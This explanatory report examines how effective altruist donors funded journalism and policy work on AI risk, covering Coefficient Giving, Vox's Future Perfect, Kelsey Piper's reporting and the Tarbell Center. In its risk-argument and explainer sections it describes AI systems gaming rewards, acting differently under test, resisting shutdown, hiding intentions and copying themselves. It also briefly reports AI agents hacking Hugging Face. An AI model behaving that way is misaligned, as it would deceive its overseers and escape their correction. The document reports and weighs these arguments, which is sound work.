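# Effective altruist funding, political journalism and elected officials: how arguments about AI risk spread

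## Effective altruism, its funders and the argument about AI risk

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. It began among British philosophers and now has charities, grantmakers and career advisers. Since 2018, some of its donors have also paid for journalism and policy staff. Part of that spending has helped bring warnings about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence into mainstream news and government offices. People disagree about how much of the spread of these warnings is due to the money.

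### From malaria to AI

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) dates effective altruism (EA) to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. EA spread in universities, philanthropy and online forums through the 2010s, with malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare among its main causes, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Forlini cites a 2024 survey by the movement's own forum in which the average age was 32, about 69% of members were men and 70% leaned left.

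The same habit of comparing causes led effective altruists from malaria to AI. Coefficient Giving (2025), the largest funder discussed here, ranks causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much more money would help). An event that could kill everyone scores so high on importance that even a small chance of it can outrank a certain but limited harm. If an event would kill all eight billion people now alive, a programme that lowers its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future is a leading moral priority. On this view extinction is much worse still, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. Longtermists therefore give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction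 or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave Smith (2026) nearly the same account of its early interest in AI in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said that the probability looked low but the possible outcome was enormous, and that this combination justified attention.

The "one in a million" figure is the weak point, because nobody can observe a fall in the probability of extinction the way a malaria charity can count deaths. Coefficient concedes something close to this. It finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful when a goal is hard to measure, such as lowering the chance of catastrophe from bioterrorism, and relies on qualitative comparison. So a movement that became known for measuring results works largely from informed judgement in this area.

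The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. It overlaps with EA but is distinct from it. Forlini notes that many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but an effective altruist can give to malaria charities and hold no view on AI, and an engineer can work on AI safety without any interest in EA. The line between the movements is blurred at Anthropic. Scribner cites a *Time* report that found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Officials in the Trump administration, who attacked EA by name in September 2026, tend to treat the two movements as one.

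### The argument about AI risk

Many effective altruists are drawn to this work because they believe advanced AI could well destroy humanity unless people find ways to keep it obedient to human instructions and values. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to popularise the reasoning behind this belief with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The argument about AI risk starts from the observation that developers keep building more capable systems and that no known law stops this growth at the human level. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and now funds work on AI risk, told the BBC in December 2026 that the growth is exponential because AI is helping to build more AI (Dina 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*). For years the usual objection was that progress would stall far short of human ability, but events have weakened that objection. A narrower doubt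 about pace remains. Chips, power stations and laboratory experiments take time however clever the software is, so skill at code and mathematics may not quickly turn into power over the physical world.

The next step in the argument is that goals are hard to specify and check. Developers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding outputs that score well, and the score only approximates what they want. A model rewarded when graders like its answers may learn to please graders rather than to be right. Tests do not fully expose the difference, because a model with an unintended aim can behave exactly as intended while it is being tested. Sceptics answer that models trained on human writing understand ordinary intentions fairly well, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to fix any that do not. Those who worry about the risk reply that a system can understand what people want without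 acting on it.

If a capable system has the wrong aim, its operators could switch it off or retrain it. But for almost any aim, being shut down or given a different aim makes success less likely, so a system that plans well has a reason to avoid both. This argument doesn't assume malice or a fear of death. The main objection is that it describes an ideal planner with one fixed goal, while a trained network may have many weak tendencies that vary with context, including a readiness to accept correction. Only experiments on actual models can settle which description fits.

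The fourth step is that people might not be able to recover from an AI failure. Aviation became safe partly because investigators could study each crash and engineers could change the next aircraft. If an AI system copied itself beyond its operators' reach, or gained control of things people cannot live without, people might not get a chance to try again. Critics think that smaller failures would come first and give warning, and that defenders would have powerful AI of their own.

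These steps imply that work on safeguards has to begin before anyone can prove the danger. Much of the resistance is political. According to Dina, the BBC noted that some people dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead, while others see stark predictions as product hype.

Since all four steps must hold, their probabilities multiply. If each has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. At 90% each, it is about 66%. Two readers who both find every step plausible can therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. The funding case that Berger describes requires only a low probability of catastrophe. Tallinn told the BBC that he expects "extinction in the next few years" if AI does not stay under human control. A columnist can urge readers to take the funding case seriously without asking them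 to accept Tallinn's prediction, and critics of the coverage sometimes conflate the two.

### The funders

Most effective altruist funding comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former reporter at *The Wall Street Journal* (Coacci, 2025). Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the funds, while Coefficient Giving studies causes and recommends grants. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017), and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. In September 2026, Smith put its total giving at $7 billion and expected about $2 billion for that year. Other donors also contributed more than $100 million in 2024 and over twice that in 2025.

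Coefficient has made grants for AI safety since 2015. One of its grantees, Redwood Research, received $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that the early bets on AI "have aged really well". This is a funder's assessment of its own record, but the Redwood case gives it some support.

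Coefficient funds many causes besides AI. Its largest grants include at least $300 million to the Malaria Consortium and $200 million to Evidence Action, which both work on health in poor countries. It was also an early funder of campaigns to build more housing, and in 2025 it launched a $120 million fund for economic growth and scientific progress. A Coefficient grant to a magazine or columnist therefore does not prove an interest in AI, and one has to look up what the grant was for.

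Tallinn gives on a smaller scale and with a narrower focus. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* describes how he helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, he reports that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024, exceeding the $42 million he owed under a pledge tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. Part of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where outside evaluators advise him on which grants to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that it had twelve evaluators in 2025, three of them anonymous. The nine named evaluators include Zvi Mowshowitz and Nathan Labenz, who both regularly publish commentary on AI.

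The EA Infrastructure Fund is a smaller pool of money from individual donors. Its managers make grants to projects that help the EA community grow and work well. The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as making grants, and is best known for its open letter of March 2023, in which it asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Moskovitz and Tuna have given it $1 million, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, made a much larger gift. The institute belongs more to the AI safety movement than to EA.

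Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was another very large donor and EA's most prominent public supporter. His foundations gave quickly and widely, with AI risk among their priorities. The giving stopped when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. The collapse damaged EA's reputation and left some grantees with money that defrauded customers had a claim to.

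### Financial ties to AI companies

In 2017 Open Philanthropy donated $30 million to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy received no shares, but it gained influence. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025). He was later hired by Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president.

The ties to Anthropic are investments that have become very valuable. Moskovitz was an early investor. Coacci writes that he and Tuna moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, the couple did this to avoid personal profit, and that they have not disclosed which nonprofit holds the stake. The transfer addresses the charge that they could get richer from Anthropic's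 success, but some interest remains, because the money available for charity rises and falls with the company as long as the vehicle holds its shares.

Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) recounts that Dario Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn in early 2021 while looking for investors in Anthropic, and that the investment made Tallinn a billionaire. He led the company's first large funding round, of $124 million, and his stake is now reportedly worth about $18 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years*). That valuation is second-hand and changes with the share price. In December 2026 Tallinn called for a halt to AI training, which seems at odds with the idea that he spreads alarm for financial gain. But he would let companies keep using current models, and it is hard to say how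 a freeze on those terms would affect a leading developer's shares.

FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic. The bankruptcy estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying customers.

Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list and requires them to report potential conflicts of interest. These rules cover employees' own conduct but do little about a newer tie between Anthropic and the funder itself. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, a stake worth $112 billion at the November 2026 share offering price. Sataua (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares. Smith expects Coefficient to be one of the two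 main channels for the new AI fortunes, though Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". If the money arrives, Coefficient will depend more on people whose wealth comes from a company that its grantees are supposed to scrutinise.

### How philanthropy pays for news

Foundations support journalism on many subjects, in a few standard ways. General support goes to an outlet to spend as it likes. A restricted grant pays for a stated purpose, such as a series, an investigation or a regular beat. Open Philanthropy, for example, recommended $30,000 towards a documentary film about abuse in European animal farming. The funder of such a project picks the subject even if it never sees a script. The last common arrangement is the placement fellowship, in which an outside body pays the salary of a reporter who works in someone else's newsroom, as the Tarbell Center does for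 journalists who cover AI. Similar schemes place advisers in government offices.

The usual safeguard is a firewall, a rule that bars a funder from choosing, editing or blocking the work it pays for. Many outlets also tell readers about financial ties that bear on a story. A firewall doesn't stop an editor from wondering whether a grant will be renewed, and it doesn't affect a subject that the funder and newsroom agreed on before the writing began. Limiting a newsroom's dependence on a funder helps with the worry about renewal. GiveWell, for instance, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses, and a newsroom could adopt a similar rule.

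Funding may influence who gets hired, which subjects get covered and what readers conclude, and each effect needs separate evidence. Hiring is the easiest to document, because grant databases and staff pages show who paid for a job. Berger has spoken openly about a similar effect in government, telling Smith that philanthropy now supports the kind of experts regulators could later hire. But a record of payment does not show that, without the grant, the job would have gone to someone with other views or would not have existed.

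Agenda-setting is influence over what people think about, as distinct from what they conclude. To show that a grant had this effect, a researcher would want to count an outlet's stories about AI before and after the grant and compare the change with that at similar outlets without such funding. The comparison matters because AI became major news everywhere after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so editors at outlets without grants also had plenty of reason to assign stories about it.

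Readers' conclusions are the hardest to trace. Someone can read about AI risk every week and still think it is nonsense. An experiment that randomly assigns people to read different articles can measure the effect of a single article, but rarely the effect of years of coverage. A poll that finds more worry after a run of such articles cannot by itself separate the effect of the articles from the effect of the events they described.

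## Future Perfect: effective altruist journalism at Vox

Vox, the American news site that Ezra Klein and Matthew Yglesias helped to found, opened a section called Future Perfect on 15 October 2018. Its writers set out to cover the news from an effective altruist perspective, and within ten weeks they had published a long explainer on AI as a threat to humanity. Its creators have talked about the section unusually freely, so we know fairly well who paid for it, who was hired and what they hoped to achieve.

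### How the section began

The idea for the section came out of an old argument between Klein and Dylan Matthews. When they covered procedural details in the Senate together at *The Washington Post*, Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would answer that if they covered what was really important, they would write only about malaria. Kelsey Piper, one of the section's first staff writers, told this story in *Future Perfect*, a talk she gave at an EA conference in October 2019. When the Rockefeller Foundation offered Vox money for journalism that stepped back from the daily news, Matthews and Klein "jumped on it".

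The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 over 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox’s new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). Rockefeller is an old, general-purpose American foundation, not an EA body. Its spokesman, Matt Herrick, explained the grant without mentioning AI. He said that newly wealthy donors were placing big bets against poverty and that Vox would examine the social impact of those bets. The money paid for new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Matthews leave the politics beat. Matthews had already written for Vox about giving a kidney to a stranger. He told Nieman Lab that subjects such as animal welfare got too little attention because editors treated them as a special interest.

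Piper came from the EA community. She had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student, written a blog for years and headed the writing team at the company Triplebyte. In February 2019 she gave an interview to 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, published with a transcript as *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). In it she said she had joined Vox "for EA reasons", because it seemed one of the best ways she could improve the world. She also said that Rockefeller gave the section very little editorial direction.

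EA money did not pay for Future Perfect's first year, which included its best-known article on AI. The section's EA outlook came from its staff, so a search limited to grants from EA funders would miss its connection to the movement.

### Later donors

Rockefeller did not renew the grant. Piper told her audience that the foundation was not especially unhappy, but that the project had been a stretch from its usual work. Later donors were closer to effective altruism. The EA Forum's reference entry *Future Perfect*, which draws on Vox's support page, lists James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023).

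Much as GiveWell does for health charities, Animal Charity Evaluators assesses animal charities and raises money for the ones it recommends. Piper told Wiblin and Harris that its staff were also among the experts she spoke to for an article on animal advocacy, which reported better evidence for campaigns aimed at companies than for leaflets urging people to go vegetarian. The grant shows how small the circle of experts, donors and reporters was, though it came after the article and so cannot have shaped it.

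McClave, a trader at the Manhattan firm Jane Street, runs the BEMC Foundation with his wife, Emily Berger. *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (Tolan, 2024), a CNN report, put the foundation's gifts to Future Perfect at about $2.5 million, more than six times the Rockefeller grant. Cause IQ, which summarises charities' tax filings, describes funding Future Perfect as the foundation's primary focus and also lists a $1 million grant to GiveWell. This pattern of giving is typical of EA, but the couple have little public profile and declined to comment to CNN, so it is hard to say how they see their relation to the movement.

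McClave also invested early in Anthropic. He joined the funding round that Tallinn led in 2021 and the next one, which Sam Bankman-Fried led, according to the EA Forum. A major donor to Future Perfect therefore had a financial interest in a company that its reporters might cover.

Vox has a firewall against this sort of pressure. Under its guidelines, in a copy from July 2026, editorial leaders decide whether to remove an article, and funders never direct or influence that decision (Vox 2026). Vox's author page *Kelsey Piper* adds that editors make decisions separately from fundraising, and that writers disclose relevant personal donations to organisations they cover. In 2019 Piper was stricter, saying the section would probably refuse money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism, since readers "and possibly us" might then doubt its freedom to speak. Taking money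 from an individual got round that problem, but an investor in an AI company has a commercial interest in how the press treats that company and its rivals, which is arguably a more serious conflict than the one Piper wanted to avoid.

### "Not an EA project"

Piper told the conference that she, Matthews and Klein were all effective altruists, and that they were doing Future Perfect because they thought it could do a lot of good. She also said that "Future Perfect is not an EA project". She compared its writers to sports reporters, who assume that their readers care about sport. Future Perfect's writers assume that theirs care about the most important questions in the world. She said they would send readers to GiveWell for as long as it seemed the best place to give, but would report in detail if it turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts. The name was also meant to keep some distance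 from effective altruism, because Vox wanted editorial independence and many effective altruists did not want the public to blame the movement for a news site's mistakes.

This is a reasonable position, since most specialist journalism works from shared premises. But the analogy fits less well with Piper's hopes for the section, because a sports desk has little need to recruit fans. She hoped that some readers would buy Toby Ord's book about existential risk, visit the EA Forum or become more involved in the community, and that in five years some people would be at EA conferences because of Future Perfect. She also found many of her stories on the EA Forum, and she invited her listeners to email her when an article felt "like more of a problem article than a good article". Any good reporter wants to hear about errors, but Piper was also asking for the movement's opinion on whether a story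 would have bad effects.

She was thinking particularly of AI. One simple account of the danger is that technology companies will do something stupid, so governments should regulate them first. She thought it more accurate to say that anyone who builds advanced AI, whether a company, a government or a charity, will face very hard technical problems, and that even rules that seem strict might not prevent a bad result. She worried that coverage would spread the first account when the public needed to understand the second, and would use up goodwill on the wrong measures. This suggests that she did not regard more coverage of AI risk as good in itself.

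None of Piper's figures on reach is for articles about AI, and she said only that those did "pretty well". An article on the backlash against plant-based meat drew 2.5 million readers in a few days, and the most popular pieces regularly reached millions, while articles on global health seldom got far beyond about 10,000 loyal readers. GiveWell's donors attributed roughly $250,000 of their 2018 gifts to Vox. Piper said this was probably an undercount, because many donors give no reason or give directly to the charities, but that only part of it could be due to Future Perfect, which had opened in mid-October. She also said that senators often shared "our" articles about their policies and that Barack Obama had recommended some, but she did not say which, and "our" could mean Vox as a whole.

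The moderator, Nathan Labenz, who has since advised on grants for Tallinn's fund, asked what would happen if the section had to rely on advertising. Piper thought Vox would have kept the writers but moved them towards AI and plant-based meat, the subjects that drew readers. If she was right, the grants mainly protected coverage of global poverty that few people clicked on, and the share of stories about AI would have risen without them. This is one insider's guess, made before ChatGPT existed, but it is some evidence against the idea that donors had to pay Vox to be interested in AI.

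Piper had modest hopes for the AI coverage, telling Wiblin and Harris that very few complicated ideas stick after one 2,000-word article. She wanted a talented student who chose to work on AI safety to hear from friends and family that it sounded important, rather than like a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing". This is closer to agenda-setting than to persuasion, because the goal was for readers to accept that AI risk is a sensible thing for some people to work on. Piper admitted that the effect would be very hard to quantify.

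### The 2018 explainer

Piper's first article on the subject, *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018), appeared less than three weeks after the launch. The explainer, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), followed on 21 December. In it, she works through nine questions, from what AI is to how worried the reader should be. Near the top, she reports that many researchers believe carelessly deployed advanced AI "could end all life on earth". Vox later changed this to say that it could "permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The new wording is less frightening and more exact, since existential risk includes disasters that people survive.

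Piper begins with harms that already existed. A program that predicts which convicted criminals will reoffend learns from the records of a biased justice system, so its predictions are likely to be biased too. Rosie Campbell, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argues in the article that such failures are small versions of the larger danger, because in both cases people tell a system to do one thing and want another. Piper then takes examples from a list kept by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump and rewarded them for the height of their feet, but the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. In another, a program playing an old Atari game found a bug that made a key reappear, and used it to score again and again.

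Piper then presents the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that a capable planner will resist being shut down. Her example is a chess program that takes over more computers because, like capturing a bishop, this helps it win. In her most extreme scenario, a system told to estimate a number with high confidence kills everyone so that it can use all the world's hardware. She says people might be unable to turn such a machine off because it could hide its intentions or email copies of itself elsewhere. She adds that even with good precautions, humanity's safety would depend on the least careful developer.

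Piper's argument is weakest where it moves from the games to the catastrophe. She writes that AI systems will work to preserve themselves and accumulate resources, and that they "already do that" in the form of odd glitches. Her examples show programs exploiting a badly chosen score, which is good evidence that goals are hard to specify, but not that AI systems already seek self-preservation or resources. None of the programs was trying to survive, and her only support for self-preservation was Omohundro's theoretical argument.

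Piper gives doubters a fair amount of space, but not always much of their reasoning. She sets out the view that AI methods needed too much data and careful tuning to lead to general intelligence, and cites the disappointing record of self-driving cars. She presents the view of Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, through the headline of an opinion piece denying that experts see a threat, and gives the headline of Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe's reply. She mentions Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic, mostly as someone who agrees that people should work on safety anyway. He did agree, but this emphasis makes the disagreement look narrower than it was.

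The article is inconsistent about expert opinion. Piper says there is no consensus, "far from it", but later writes that most experts in AI consider it a much larger extinction risk than climate change. She cites no survey for this, only that analysts of existential risk doubt that climate change would kill everyone. Those analysts were a small group, many of them close to EA, and their view of climate change is weak evidence of what most AI researchers thought.

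Many of the article's sources came from the same network. Russell and Campbell worked at the Berkeley center, and Piper also relied on Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford and on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. She told readers that she had given money to MIRI in 2017 and 2018, an appropriate and uncommon disclosure. CHAI (2018), the Berkeley center, posted a notice headlined "CHAI Influences Vox Article", though the notice records only that Piper had quoted two of its people. The explainer also appears in Open Philanthropy's *In the News*, a selection of coverage of the funder and its grantees. The EA Handbook (2020) used the article, which Rockefeller's money had helped to produce, as an introductory reading, and Giving Compass, a site that advises donors, attached a list of ways to fund AI safety to it.

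Eight years later, the passages on what AI could not do are the most outdated. Piper described OpenAI as a very new nonprofit and repeated an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. She was right about the importance of computing power, observing that algorithms that had seemed useless often worked well once researchers could run them on bigger machines. AI that helps build better AI was a thought experiment in 2018 and now exists. Piper also thought that giving AI systems internet access was probably a terrible idea, and she correctly predicted that developers would do it anyway.

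The example of a machine that destroys the world to refine an estimate has held up less well, since today's leading systems don't obviously pursue one goal above everything else. Piper did anticipate that an advanced AI would "understand just fine" what people value. Her conclusion was also milder than her title. She asked readers to support research before the technology arrived, and left open whether they should be afraid.

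### Reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements

An explainer of this kind depends on the judgement of sympathetic experts, whereas Piper's work in May 2024 relied on documents. On 17 May she reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them, for life, to criticise the company or even to admit that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, which for many was probably worth millions of dollars. Willison (2024), a software developer, reproduced the key passage on his blog that day.

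Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He conceded that the provision should not have been in any document, and said he had not known about it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Piper's second article, five days after the first, cast doubt on his account. She had obtained hundreds of pages of leaked documents, and Vox published the most important. In two cases the company had given people seven days to sign long and complicated papers. A separation letter stated plainly that departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed it, according to a passage of the article quoted by mhlakhani (2024). Altman himself had signed papers in April 2023 for the company that handled the shares, and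 Business Insider reported that these contained similar powers.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* concluded that Altman did seem to have known. The evidence does not quite show that, because a chief executive's signature makes him responsible for a document but does not prove that he read every clause. The case against Kwon is stronger, because the demand appeared in a short letter above his name. OpenAI backed down. *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a memo, seen by CNBC, in which the company told former staff that it would not cancel their shares or enforce the ban on criticism. A spokesperson also said that it would drop the clause from its standard papers.

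This was accountability reporting by any normal standard, but it is less clear how much it proves about a committed writer's independence, because the story suited the AI safety movement. Some of the people OpenAI had silenced were worried about safety, and OpenAI was the main rival of Anthropic, which the Future Perfect donor McClave had backed. No evidence suggests that McClave had any part in the story, and the documents are damaging regardless of who benefits. Anthropic had also put concealed non-disparagement clauses into some of its severance agreements, and it backed down after the criticism of OpenAI.

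### Bankman-Fried as subject and donor

Piper had faced a more uncomfortable case in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, because Sam Bankman-Fried had given money to her section. She sent him questions on Twitter and published his answers. He expressed contempt for regulators and appeared to admit that some of his talk about ethics had been for show, although readers disagreed about how to take that reply. He then complained that he had been talking to a friend and had not meant the messages to be public. Piper answered that they were not friends, that she had interviewed him as a journalist in May, and that she had emailed him from her Vox account to say she was writing about the conversation.

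In *Kelsey Piper's recent interview of SBF*, a discussion on the EA Forum, several people called Piper's conduct manipulative, and one argued that she had a higher duty than other reporters because she was "the EA journalist". Others thought Sam Bankman-Fried had enough experience with the press to know the rules. "It is not my job to protect EA," Piper wrote. She said that she shared many of the forum's values, but that her work had its own obligations, including finding out what had happened to about $10 billion.

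The interview is better evidence of independence than the OpenAI stories, since it hurt a donor and embarrassed the movement. But it is a limited test, because Bankman-Fried was already ruined. Blockworks' *News Startup Semafor To Return Funds Linked to FTX Founder* quotes a podcaster who said of all the outlets Bankman-Fried had supported, "They all took it, and none of them broke the story." Nearly every outlet that had taken nothing missed the fraud too, so the remark doesn't show that the money bought silence. Even so, a firewall that stops a donor from interfering does not make reporters curious about the donor.

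A foundation that Bankman-Fried ran with his brother Gabe gave Future Perfect $200,000 for a project on obstacles to technological progress and innovation. Mediaite's *Vox Media to Return Most of Grant it Got* reported that Vox put the project on hold and planned to give the balance to a restitution fund if one was set up. Vox had already spent $14,000, according to CoinGape. The same foundation had promised the investigative newsroom ProPublica (2022) $5 million for reporting on pandemics and biosecurity; ProPublica received $1.6 million and agreed in November 2023 to return it to the FTX estate. The Fine Print's *Sam Bankman-Fried's media money* (2022) also lists $500,000 for The Intercept and an investment of unknown size in the news start-up Semafor. Neither the Vox project nor the ProPublica grant was for coverage of AI.

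### Matthews joins Coefficient Giving

The three effective altruists whom Piper named in 2019 have all since left Vox, Klein for *The New York Times* and Piper for *The Argument*. Matthews joined a funder, Coefficient Giving, in December 2025 as an associate program officer for Abundance and Growth, according to his staff page, *Dylan Matthews*. He works on grants from its fund for economic growth and scientific progress, which is separate from its AI safety programme.

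The appointment is no evidence that Matthews shaped his journalism to please a future employer, and he had been open about his sympathies from the start. The wider problem is that reporting jobs are disappearing, and a writer on philanthropy who knows that large foundations hire people like him has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Vox's rules on grants and donations do not address that incentive. In 2019, Piper thought Future Perfect should probably refuse direct funding from the organisation that now employs Matthews.

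## The Tarbell Center: paying for AI reporters in other newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that Cillian Crosson founded in 2022, pays for reporters who work in other organisations' newsrooms. Its fellows have reported for *Time*, Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and NBC News. Their work appears under those outlets' names, whereas Future Perfect's donors paid for a section with its own name and a declared outlook. Nearly all of Tarbell's known funding comes from donors in the EA and AI safety movements, so the center is probably the most direct link between those donors and ordinary news reporting.

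### From application to newsroom

Tarbell's main programme is a year-long placement fellowship. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applications for the class of 2027–28 closed on 22 November 2026, and applicants take a work test in December and January. Tarbell then interviews candidates, newsrooms interview them in February and March, and the selected fellows hear in late March. Host newsrooms therefore have a say in whom they get, but they meet only candidates Tarbell has already screened. In October 2025 Tarbell was hiring staff to vet more than 2,000 applications and planned to take 20 fellows.

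Fellows begin in June with three months of full-time training in AI and the basics of journalism, mostly online, with guest lectures and graded assignments. They then meet for a week-long summit, and from September to May they work as reporters in a newsroom. Tarbell pays them between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience. The top stipend for the class of 2025 was $50,000. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) reports that early-career fellows in the following class received $60,000 to $80,000.

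Tarbell has paid to extend placements for another year, so a newsroom can have a full-time AI reporter for up to 21 months without paying the salary. Tarbell's partners now include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today* and *Scientific American*.

Fellows at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media answer to editors there and not to Tarbell, according to people familiar with the arrangements cited in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025). *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

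A request for disclosure is weak because newsrooms can decline it. Tarbell may be reluctant to press harder, because a funder that dictates what appears beside an article is starting to interfere with it. But Tarbell could make a standard disclosure a condition of every placement, agreed before the fellow arrives, without reading or changing any stories.

The arrangement is not unusual. Report for America places reporters in local newsrooms on much the same terms. Report Local's *Funding Guidelines* leave full editorial control with the host and give donors no influence over content. Report for America (2026) announced 78 placements in May, several times the number in a Tarbell class. But its reporters cover whatever local subjects lack coverage, from schools to water supplies, whereas Tarbell's fellows all cover AI, on which Tarbell's main donors have strong views.

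Tarbell had seven fellows in its 2024 class and 16 in 2025, and planned 20 for 2026, including five senior fellows. At nine months each, 16 fellows provide 12 reporter-years of work, and 20 would provide 15. That is very little compared with all of technology journalism, but it could matter a good deal inside one newsroom. If an outlet with three AI reporters takes a fellow, Tarbell pays for about a quarter of its AI reporting capacity.

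Some of the effect comes after the fellowships end. By Tarbell's count, 42% of those who had completed a full-time fellowship had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets by September 2025. Their employers now pay them, so a search for current funding would not show their connection to Tarbell.

### Whom Tarbell wants to recruit

Tarbell has promised on its website to judge applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". When recruiting for the class of 2025 on the EA Forum, however, the Tarbell Fellowship described its ideal applicants as aspiring journalists who were already worried about the possible dangers of advanced AI. It added that people who want to reduce those risks had neglected journalism, and that reporters could help draw attention to particular policy proposals and safety standards.

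In the notice, Tarbell asked for people who already held a view on the main question they would be reporting on. That is hard to reconcile with the promise on the website, even though an organisation naturally words a notice for its readers and people can worry about AI without belonging to any movement. Newsrooms also hire environment reporters who care about the environment. The opening description on Tarbell's current page no longer mentions concern and is addressed to journalists and specialists "interested in covering artificial intelligence".

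Tarbell was franker with donors about what it hoped to change. In September 2025 it posted an appeal on Manifund, a site where people fund AI safety and EA projects. The appeal argued that advanced AI could arrive within five to 20 years and might cause society-wide disasters. It said reporters could hold companies to their voluntary safety promises, expose lobbying, and recognise early accidents as warnings of worse ones. But newsrooms were short of money and staff, and many journalists doubted that such AI was near or that it posed dangers of that size. Tarbell thought they were sceptical largely because few of them had studied the evidence. It wanted newsrooms to treat AI with at least as much urgency as climate change, and aimed to support 10,000 stories by 2030.

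This is an openly stated agenda-setting goal. Tarbell's diagnosis has held up on the speed of AI progress, since most reporters who dismissed the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years were not following the research. It applies less well to the danger, because some people who know the technology thoroughly think catastrophe is unlikely. A training programme that attributes doubt to ignorance may leave its students poorly prepared to report those people's views.

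In *Some personal thoughts about working at Tarbell* (2025), operations director Sawyer Bernath explained why Tarbell does not just place reporters who believe AI could cause human extinction. Bernath wrote that Tarbell is not an advocacy organisation and often funds reporting its staff disagree with. The staff are probably wrong about some things, Bernath argued, and would never find out if they supported only people who agreed with them. Bernath also wrote that if Tarbell filled newsrooms with people convinced of extinction risk and had them write about little else, critics would accuse it of manipulating journalism, "and they'd be right!" Finally, Bernath said that editors want stories about ordinary AI subjects far more than stories about extinction.

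The denial is more credible than it would be in a press statement because Bernath wrote it to recruit staff on the EA Forum, where many readers would have been glad to hear that Tarbell was spreading their ideas. Fear of being caught is a poor safeguard, since it works only while someone is looking, but the practical reason does not depend on anyone's good intentions. A fellow who pitches a story on runaway superintelligence will probably write about school cheating instead if that is what the editor wants.

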